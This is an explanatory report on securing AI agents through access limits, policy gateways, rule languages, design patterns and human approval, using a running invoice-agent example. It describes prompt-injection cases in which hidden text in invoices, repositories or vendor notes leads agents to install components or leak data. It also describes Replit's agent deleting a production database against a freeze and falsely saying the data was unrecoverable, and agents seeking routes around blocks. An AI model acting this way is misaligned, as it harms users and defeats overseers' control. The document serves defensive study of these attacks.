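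The attackers found a token on the first engineer's computer that allowed its holder to deploy containers. On 29 October they logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the credentials stolen from the first to deploy a container, and ran a script. The script targeted the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. Five wallets sent the attackers 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, and other currencies followed. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies.

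The published accounts omit the details that matter most for judging the AI tool: what it was, whose permissions it used and how it gave access to two more computers. It may have been a confused deputy, using its own wide access on behalf of whoever controlled the second engineer's computer, or it may equally have been ordinary software with a weak login. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the company found fault with those controls.

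In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the rest was familiar, including reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal says. If he is right, ordinary access restrictions could have stopped the theft at several points.

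The deployment token is the clearest of them. The attackers used the first engineer's credentials from the third engineer's computer, so the deployment system would have blocked them if it had accepted the token only from the computer it belonged to. A short token lifetime might also have helped, since the theft came nine days after the AI tool was hijacked. It would have been weaker protection, because attackers who still controlled the first engineer's computer could perhaps have obtained a new token. Segal suggests that engineers isolate unfamiliar code by running it in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards, and never directly on a work computer.

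### When tight limits get in the way

The main objection to these restrictions is that nobody can list in advance what an agent will need, because the agent chooses its own steps. If the invoice is for 42 chairs and the order is for 40, the agent may need the warehouse's delivery record, which its task token does not cover. The agent then either gives up or pays the wrong amount.

People respond to such failures by loosening the limits. The organisation in the procurement scenario gave its agent broad access to avoid friction. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work may also push employees towards tools the company governs less closely. The AgentDojo test described earlier suggests that limits need not obstruct legitimate work much. But a company's tasks are less predictable than a benchmark's, which are known in advance.

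OpenAI proposes time-limited grants for legitimate tasks that outgrow an agent's scope. The agent pauses and requests more access, and a policy or a person decides whether to grant it. For example, the manufacturer could let the invoice agent read the delivery record for one order for ten minutes, after which the permission would expire automatically. If grants were permanent, each unusual invoice would leave the agent with a little more access, and after a year it might be able to read most of the company's records.

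The agent's requests for more access can also show that its original scope was too narrow. If it asks for delivery records every day, the manufacturer should add them to the scope. OpenAI recommends that operators be able to see which limit blocked a task and what would justify an exception. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise advise organisations to start with little access and expand it as they gain experience.

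How well this works depends on the job. Processing invoices is repetitive, so after a few weeks most of the agent's needs will be known and requests should be rare. A coding agent that works on a different problem each day will request access far more often, and somebody has to spend time on each request unless a rule can settle it.

An attacker can also trick an agent into requesting more access. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the code repository instructs the agent to install an unapproved component. If the agent then requests permission to install it, the request may look like a normal part of the task. Whoever decides on the request should therefore see the exact resource and the intended effect, and should not rely on the agent's explanation. Ten minutes is enough time to copy an entire supplier database, so any access granted must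 be limited in scope as well as duration.

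## How are an agent's actions limited once it has access?

In OpenAI's example of the lapsing subscription, the invoice agent has access to the payment system but no authority to commit the company to a contract. Suppose the subscription is to a document-signing service and renews for $900. The vendor is in the supplier records and the amount is far below the $10,000 threshold, so the payment goes through. To prevent such a payment, the manufacturer has to limit the agent's actions as well as its access.

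The payment system could have stopped the renewal by accepting a payment from the agent only if the payment cited an invoice that matched an open purchase order. The agent cannot create purchase orders, and the renewal had none, so it would have gone to a clerk. This rule doesn't require anyone to define a contract, but it would also hold up the electricity bill, which has no purchase order either. The manufacturer would need a separate list of recurring bills, with an expected range for each.

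### Tools and parameters

The most basic limit is a list of permitted tools. The invoice agent has five tools, which let it read the mailbox, look up orders, look up suppliers, submit payments and send email. If the policy gateway blocks every other tool, no text in an invoice can make the agent create a new supplier.

A list of allowed tools is too coarse on its own. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage servers, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program are running. Setting the number to five is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the program down. Both actions use the same tool, so only a rule about the parameter can distinguish them.

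For the payment tool, the manufacturer might require that:

- the payee is the supplier named on the purchase order;
- the amount is no higher than the price on the order;
- no earlier payment has the same supplier and invoice number;
- the free-text reference contains the invoice number and nothing else.

If an invoice lists 42 chairs but the order was for 40, it fails the second test, and the agent has to pay for 40 or pass the case on. The last rule stops the agent from leaking bank details in the reference field of a transfer.

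### Amounts, totals and rates

The $10,000 threshold limits the loss from a single mistake, and the $50,000 hold limits the loss from a series of them. A rate limit of, say, 20 payments an hour gives people time to notice the series. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits as a way to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt attacks. The threshold should apply to each invoice as well as each payment, or the agent could pay a $30,000 invoice in three parts without anyone's approval.

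Limits on totals are hard to enforce when several agents can act under them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two others, each of which may also buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company ends up with two items. Similarly, if two copies of the invoice agent run in parallel with $8,000 left before the hold, each can check the total before the other pays, and then pay $7,000. The payment system can prevent this by checking the remaining amount and reserving the $7,000 in one indivisible step, so that the second copy finds only $1,000 left.

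Retries cause a related problem. Suppose the agent submits the $3,200 payment for the chairs and the connection times out. The payment may have gone through, and trying again would then pay the supplier twice. Conventional payment software gives both attempts the same identifier so that the payment system can recognise the second as a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may not repeat the request exactly. It may split the payment or switch to another tool, and the identifier then no longer matches. The manufacturer could have the payment system build the identifier from the supplier and invoice number, so that the agent doesn't control it. The $3,200 should stay reserved until someone establishes whether the first payment went through.

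### Reading, drafting and executing

Many tasks need an agent to prepare an action but not complete it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends offering a "propose" version of every tool that takes actions. The invoice agent's version could add a payment to a batch, which a separate program releases in the evening if every payment in it passes the rules. OpenAI's coding agent can similarly inspect code, run tests and draft a change, but it cannot merge the change into the product.

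The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest dividing these powers among agents, with defined roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". Having an agent write drafts limits it only if something independent of the agent decides whether to release them. If the agent can also trigger the evening release, holding drafts for that batch delays them but adds no protection.

### Dangerous combinations

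Two permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one, as when the invoice agent reads a supplier's bank details and then emails them to an outsider. A gateway can enforce a rule that once the agent has read a supplier's bank details, it can email only that supplier or the manufacturer's own staff until the run ends. The gateway has to keep a history of the run to do this. Even then, the agent could save the details in its memory and email them to someone else the next day, in a new run with an empty history. Information-flow control can address this by attaching restrictions that stay with the data wherever it goes. Zhou and Zhang also describe a system that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

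Rules about combining tools are easier to maintain if they refer to what the tools can do. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that records each tool's capabilities and effects as facts and applies rules to those facts. A ban on combining "reads confidential data" with "sends data outside" then also covers a chat tool that the manufacturer connects next year, if someone records its capabilities correctly.

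### One tool call at the gateway

A policy gateway can apply all of these rules to each tool call. The sequence for the chair payment could go as follows.

1. The model requests a payment of $3,200 to the furniture supplier. The harness sends the request to the gateway, together with the identities of the agent and the clerk and a reference to the task.
2. The gateway checks the format. A request with no invoice number goes no further.
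3. It checks that the payment tool is on the list for this task and that the tool's description has not changed since the manufacturer approved it.
4. It applies the parameter rules. For these it looks up the purchase order itself, because a misled agent could supply a false price.
5. It checks the history of earlier payments, the running total, the hourly rate and the data the agent has read during the run.
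6. It allows the call, blocks it and gives the agent a reason, or holds it for a person.
7. If it allows the call, the payment system applies its own limits before any money moves.

The gateway records its decision in the audit log whatever the outcome, as the system described in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) does.

Checks like these take very little time unless they involve a model. In *Governed MCP* (2026), a prototype gateway ran its fixed checks, including checks on format, rate and suspicious text patterns, in about 11 microseconds in total. Having a model classify the call took about 358 milliseconds, which limited the gateway to fewer than three calls a second. That rate would be enough for one invoice agent but may be too slow for a hundred agents sharing the gateway.

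### What 48 blocked attacks can show

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Aegis, a gateway that extracts the text from each tool call, scans it for signs of risk and applies configurable rules. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set before they had any effect, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99% of calls the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this, because a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

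The test shows that a company can check every call without slowing its agents down. It is much weaker evidence of how many attacks would get through in practice. If the 48 attacks were a random sample of those the gateway will face, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. But the researchers selected the attacks, so even that bound does not hold for attacks of other kinds. A fixed set also does not test how the gateway handles attackers who change their approach after a failed attempt. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis is their own tool and that independent replication would strengthen their case.

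The 1.2% false-positive rate has similar limits. It was measured on harmless database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing, and a supplier's angry email about an overdue payment may look more suspicious than any of those. Even at that rate, an agent that makes 2,000 harmless calls a day would have about 24 wrongly flagged.

In a larger test reported in *Parallax* (2026), the system's default settings blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280 attacks, but also 36% of the legitimate actions. The three attacks that got through the default settings were ambiguous cases that a model had to judge. One was a command that lists a program's environment variables. The model classified it as harmless reading, although these variables often contain keys.

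### Languages for writing the rules

A company can write its rules in ordinary program code, but researchers have also designed small languages for the purpose, which are easier to review. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced, builds each rule from an event, a condition and a response. Their example is an agent with access to someone's bank account, which must ask before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. An equivalent rule for the invoice agent might read:

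```
rule @check_account
trigger SubmitPayment
check !is_in_supplier_record
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a robot arm or drive a car. It stopped more than 90% of the unsafe code. It also prevented every hazardous action by the robot, such as pouring water on a laptop, but the robot completed fewer of its safe tasks (54.3%, down from 58.6%). The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that such rules can be written in AgentSpec, but a company would have to identify the risks itself. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87% of the risky code but missed about 30% of the robot's hazards.

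*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's tool calls with rules that depend on the task. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool, depending on the call's parameters. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. A model writes the first policy from the user's instruction, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have tampered with. The model proposes updates as the agent learns more.

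A hidden instruction in an invoice could influence those updates, so Progent compares each new policy with the old one and applies it automatically only if it allows no tool call that the old one did not. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison without using a language model. For example, once the invoice agent has read the purchase order, Progent automatically applies an update that limits the payment to $3,200, but an update that adds a new payee needs approval.

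Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction for information. If an agent is already allowed to contact a supplier, a trusted directory can settle which email address is the supplier's. But copying in somebody else because an email asks for it would go beyond the agent's authority, which the sender has no power to widen.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These figures are for a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. With a person reviewing the policies properly, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed that person's decision. With a policy that never changed after the first draft, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

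Progent's parameter rules worked better than a simpler filter that removed unneeded tools but ignored their parameters. The filter let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work, because it could only allow or block a whole tool. The gain from Progent is smaller for models that resist injection better. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

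Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as one that persuades a purchasing agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid ones. It also doesn't cover what the agent writes to its user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. A plan can also require more access than the task does. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing a report, one that uses local records and one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. A policy that fits the second plan perfectly still exposes data that the first would have kept inside.

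Some systems don't need a written rule for every case. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes one that draws up a plan for each task from trusted instructions, uses ordinary code to compare every call with the plan, and sends only the calls that deviate to a reasoning model. Another, Agent-Sentry, learns normal behaviour from past runs. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), it stops 94.3% of injections that would otherwise succeed and lets 95.1% of harmless runs through. About one in twenty harmless runs is therefore blocked, and a run that handles an unusual but genuine invoice is probably more likely than most to be blocked.

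### Designs that limit an agent from the start

A company can also design the agent so that an injected instruction can do little. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

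| Design | How the invoice agent would work | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a clerk's request into one of a few fixed actions and never receives the result | An invoice cannot influence the model, but the model cannot process invoices either |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of steps before it opens the invoice | The invoice can change the content of a step, such as the text of an email |
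| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each invoice and returns only a number or a yes or no | An invoice can falsify its own answer but not those of other invoices |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools without seeing the invoice; another reads the invoice and has no tools | The invoice can supply a false value, which ordinary software then inserts into a tool call |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a short program for the task, which then runs on the invoice | The invoice can alter the values the program handles but not its steps |
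| Context minimisation | The system turns a clerk's request into a database query and deletes the request before the model writes its answer | Text that the clerk pasted in cannot affect the answer, but text in the query results still can |

None of the designs can detect a fraudulent invoice, so the parameter rules still have to reject an inflated amount if the reading model returns one.

Fixing an agent's steps in advance makes it less flexible. An agent that fixed its steps before opening the invoice for 42 chairs cannot search the mailbox for an explanation unless the plan included a search. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current kinds of language model. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL, a system that follows the "code, then execute"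 design, reduces usefulness and requires developers to rebuild the agent, whereas a gateway fits between an existing agent and its tools.

The loss may be small for invoices, since most follow the same few steps. The manufacturer could use a fixed plan for those and send the rest to a clerk.

### Two deletions

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but that instruction existed only in the conversation. The agent still had a working connection to the live data, and no rule blocked destructive commands.

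The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then said that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones and working on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change code. The first measure restricts access and the second separates drafting from executing, so neither relies on the agent to obey the freeze.

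In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a patching agent follows an insider's instruction to delete firewall logs. Checking the insider's permissions would have stopped that request, but not the same request from a careless administrator. Limiting what the agent can do would stop both. For example, the agent could have permission to write only to the folders where software is installed. The agencies also recommend quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The agent could still install the patch under these limits.

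### Why the affected system needs its own limits

OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so a payment threshold belongs in the payment system. A gateway can block only the calls that pass through it. If the invoice agent can also run commands on its server, it may be able to contact the payment system directly. Shi and colleagues describe a similar gap in Progent, which does not cover tools built into the agent itself when Progent runs as a separate proxy.

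Restrictions can also be lost between systems. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts this credential as valid and would deliver any message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang require the set of effects that the credentials and checks make possible to fall within the set that the policy allows.

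By this standard, if the clerk authorised a payment of $3,200 to the furniture supplier, a credential that lets the invoice agent submit any single payment is too broad, because the agent could use it to pay $9,000 to another registered supplier. The manufacturer can write the payee and amount into the credential, or have the payment system look them up in the order.

A fixed rule at the last step can also catch attacks that a model missed. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) tested three layers of protection for a web-browsing agent. The last layer, which applied fixed rules just before an action, intercepted 38.2% of the attacks, including some that a model-based check had let through.

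Some limits have to stay in the gateway. The payment system has no record of which emails the agent has read, so it cannot enforce a rule about combining email reading with payments. An old accounting program may not support limits, and the manufacturer cannot add rules to a supplier's website. In those cases the gateway is the main protection, and the manufacturer has to make sure the agent has no other route to the system.

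### When a tool changes

A limit written for what a tool does today may not work if the tool changes later. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes that the gateway store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each tool's description when the company approves it. If the description changes, the hash no longer matches, and the gateway can block the tool until someone reviews it.

This does not detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its description stays the same. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and parameters stay the same. If the manufacturer's purchase-order tool did this, every lookup would disclose a price while still complying with the parameter rules.

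Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with a formal statement of what it can read, send and change, which a gateway could compare with the policy. If the statement omits an effect, the gateway can allow an action that the policy forbids, and if it lists an effect the tool cannot produce, the gateway can block legitimate work. ToolGuardian therefore observes tools in operation, tries them out in mock runs and analyses their source code, as well as using their descriptions.

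If a tool runs on a vendor's servers, the manufacturer may have no source code to analyse, and the vendor can change the tool without notice. The manufacturer can repeat its trial runs regularly and limit what the agent sends to the tool. For example, the agent can look up an order with just the order number, so it doesn't need to send the supplier's bank details.

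## When should an agent ask a person, and do people catch its errors?

A policy gateway can hold a payment until someone approves it, but the hold protects the manufacturer only if that person notices when something is wrong. In recent experiments, reviewers often missed errors, especially when requests were frequent or gave little information. The manufacturer therefore has to decide which requests a clerk should review and what the clerk should see.

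### Four ways to involve a person

If every step needs approval, the agent waits for a clerk before each tool call. For the chair invoice, the clerk would approve opening the email, looking up the order, looking up the supplier and submitting the payment, which would probably save little work compared with processing the invoice alone.

With plan approval, the agent lists its intended steps once, before the work starts, and the clerk accepts or changes them. This can catch a misunderstood task early, but the plan cannot show that the invoice bills for 42 chairs when the order was for 40, because the agent has not read the invoice yet.

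With escalation on a trigger, the agent works alone until an action meets a condition the company set in advance, such as a payment above $10,000.

Review afterwards means checking finished work, for example a sample of 20 payments every Friday. This is not strictly human escalation, because the actions have already taken effect. It suits errors that the manufacturer can undo, such as an invoice filed under the wrong project, and it can reveal cases that the triggers missed.

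In practice, people combine several forms of oversight. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupt their agents more often.

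A few well-placed checks can save time over a single check at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time spent on checking and on redoing work built on an unnoticed error. In a test with 48 participants, tasks took 13.54% less time than with confirmation only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints. The calculation assumes that people can redo a failed step. The manufacturer may not be able to recall a payment, so it needs a check before a risky payment even if that slows the task down.

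An approval step can let a person edit an action as well as accept or reject it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service can ask for simple confirmation, or it can return control to a person, who can change the details before the action goes ahead. A clerk could use the second option to change the payment to cover 40 chairs instead of 42.

### What should trigger an escalation

Designers or operators should decide when an agent must ask a person, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. Leaving this decision to the agent would be risky, because an agent that treats a forged email about a new bank account as genuine may not ask anyone to check it. The agent can still ask for help in other cases, as long as it cannot skip a required approval.

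The agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having agents stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain. OpenAI's example of the lapsing subscription suggests also considering whether the action commits the company to something new. The $900 renewal is cheap, and the manufacturer could perhaps cancel it, but nobody has decided to buy it.

The manufacturer could set these triggers for the invoice agent:

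| Trigger | Main criterion | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice is above $10,000, even if the agent splits the payment | Impact | Checks the order and the delivery |
| Payments since the last review would pass $50,000 | Impact | Looks through the payments made so far |
| The invoice gives a bank account that is not in the supplier's record | Reversibility | Phones the supplier on the number already on file |
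| The invoice has no purchase order and is not on the list of recurring bills | New commitment | Asks the department that would have ordered the goods or service |
| A draft email accepts new terms or promises a payment | New commitment | Passes it to someone who may agree to the terms |
| The invoice bills for more than the company ordered | Uncertainty | Compares the order with the delivery record |
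| A payment timed out and may or may not have gone through | Uncertainty | Checks with the bank before anyone tries again |
| The gateway has blocked three of the agent's actions in a row | Uncertainty | Finds out what the agent is trying to do |

Most of these triggers are fixed rules that the gateway or the payment system can apply. The email trigger probably needs a model, because people can accept terms in many ways. The last trigger comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which asks a person after three consecutive blocks or 20 in a session. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, so repeated blocks can mean that an agent is trying to work around its limits.

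If no clerk answers, the payment should stay on hold. A system that released payments after an hour without an answer would let an attacker get one through by requesting it when the clerks are at lunch.

If the manufacturer can write a rule, it should not rely on a trigger for asking a person instead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people without a software background set standing rules for an assistant, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant later asked to do things outside its task, they approved 133 of 199 requests. Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision to a moment when they were more likely to say yes. If the manufacturer never wants the agent to pay an unknown account, the payment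 system should reject such payments without asking a clerk to approve them.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is people's tendency to stop examining requests when they see many of them. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

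Most of those commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of single permission requests, which suggests they can be critical when they have something substantial to judge. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

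The changes people make to their settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

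Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A product that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust may therefore be adapting to a tired user's habit.

Fatigue may also affect reviews that involve more than clicking to approve. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. More approvals would be justified if the code had improved, which it might have, and the study did not measure code quality directly. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their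 comments most, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person.

Commercial agents have tended to offer either frequent permission prompts or automated review that users can barely inspect or adjust, and neither is attractive. Michael and Roesner (2026) found mostly these two approaches in the five Anthropic and OpenAI agents they examined in *How Agents Ask for Permission*.

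### Anthropic's comparison of people and an automated check

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot influence it. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans and published an experiment comparing it with human review.

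Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the system replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The classifier judged the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, from which the rest of this table follows:

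| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both the classifier and a quick human check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. This would have caught only six more dangerous commands than the classifier alone, and it would have brought back all the prompts.

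Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

With so many testers, chance has little effect on the 13.6%. It is less certain that they behaved like people protecting their own work, since they had no project or customer data to lose and were probably keen to finish. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that experts doing tasks close to their real jobs were much less prone to rely on AI uncritically than paid participants with no stake in the result. A clerk who has to answer for a $30,000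 payment would probably catch more than 13.6% of bad requests, though the experiment cannot show how many more.

The experiment also included only dangerous commands. A reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a comparison also needs the false-alarm rate. In an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. The version tested also missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

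Anthropic supplemented the experiment with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. It also relied on a model to do the grading.

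Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent, commissioned the experiment and built the classifier, and it advertises that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Longer uninterrupted runs also make its models more useful for large tasks. But Anthropic published the classifier's misses and still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also had an outside company, Apollo Research, attack the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%.

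An independent test of an earlier version gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81.0% on tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of the action unclear. They attribute the difference to testing a different workload and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's figures.

Human reviewers did considerably better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. Yan's 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group had to allow or deny every action and blocked 59.6% of those seven. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

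The participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. Some of the seven out-of-bounds actions were arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people approved. The second group's result is more worrying for the manufacturer because the model had escalated every action it should have, and people still approved almost half of them.

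### Why people defer to automated systems

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Fatigue only partly explains this bias, because it also affects careful professionals who see few cases.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. An invoice agent that has been right for months may create the same trust, although its mistakes should be much rarer than in the experiment.

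Whether people correct an AI's errors also depends on how much effort it takes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people extracted greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports, a task much like comparing an invoice with an order. According to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. If a clerk has to open three programs to verify a payment but can approve it with one click, some wrong payments will get through because of the extra effort.

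Explanations don't reliably help people catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medicine they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants who accepted a wrong answer from a web-browsing agent often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A redesigned display helped 12 participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

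Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% of the participants noticed the attack. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to verify.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer needs to know at least what the action will do, which data or money it involves and where that data or money will go. Many approval prompts show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative prompts in 31 of its reports, including a request to run an ordinary-looking script that could contain any code.

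Sometimes a reviewer cannot judge an agent's request from its details alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the reviewer can detect the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from and what the user originally ruled out.

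Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
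| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which only rearranged the information, may also have helped, but the study was too small to be sure. Even with the best screen, the volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be alert than a clerk who sees one bad invoice a month.

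For the $30,000 consulting invoice, a useful approval screen could contain the following:

| Question | What the clerk sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | A payment of $30,000, which the clerk can cancel until this evening | The request held at the gateway |
| What is it for? | 150 hours of consulting, with no purchase order | The original invoice and the order system |
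| Where will the money go? | An account that an employee added to the supplier's record nine days ago | The supplier record |
| Why is the clerk seeing it? | The invoice is above $10,000 and matches no order | The gateway's rules |

None of this comes from the agent's own account of its work. In the earlier example from Sotiropoulos, an employee approved a fraudulent payment because an assistant said it had verified the policy requirements. An agent's honest mistakes can mislead people in the same way. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, one participant believed a log entry in which the agent reported putting three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

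The approval should apply only to the details shown to the reviewer. If the amount or the account changes afterwards, the gateway should require a new approval. It should also send the reviewer's name and decision to the audit log.

### How much time reviews take

The manufacturer can estimate its reviewers' workload by multiplying three numbers:

reviewer time per day = actions per day × share escalated × time per review

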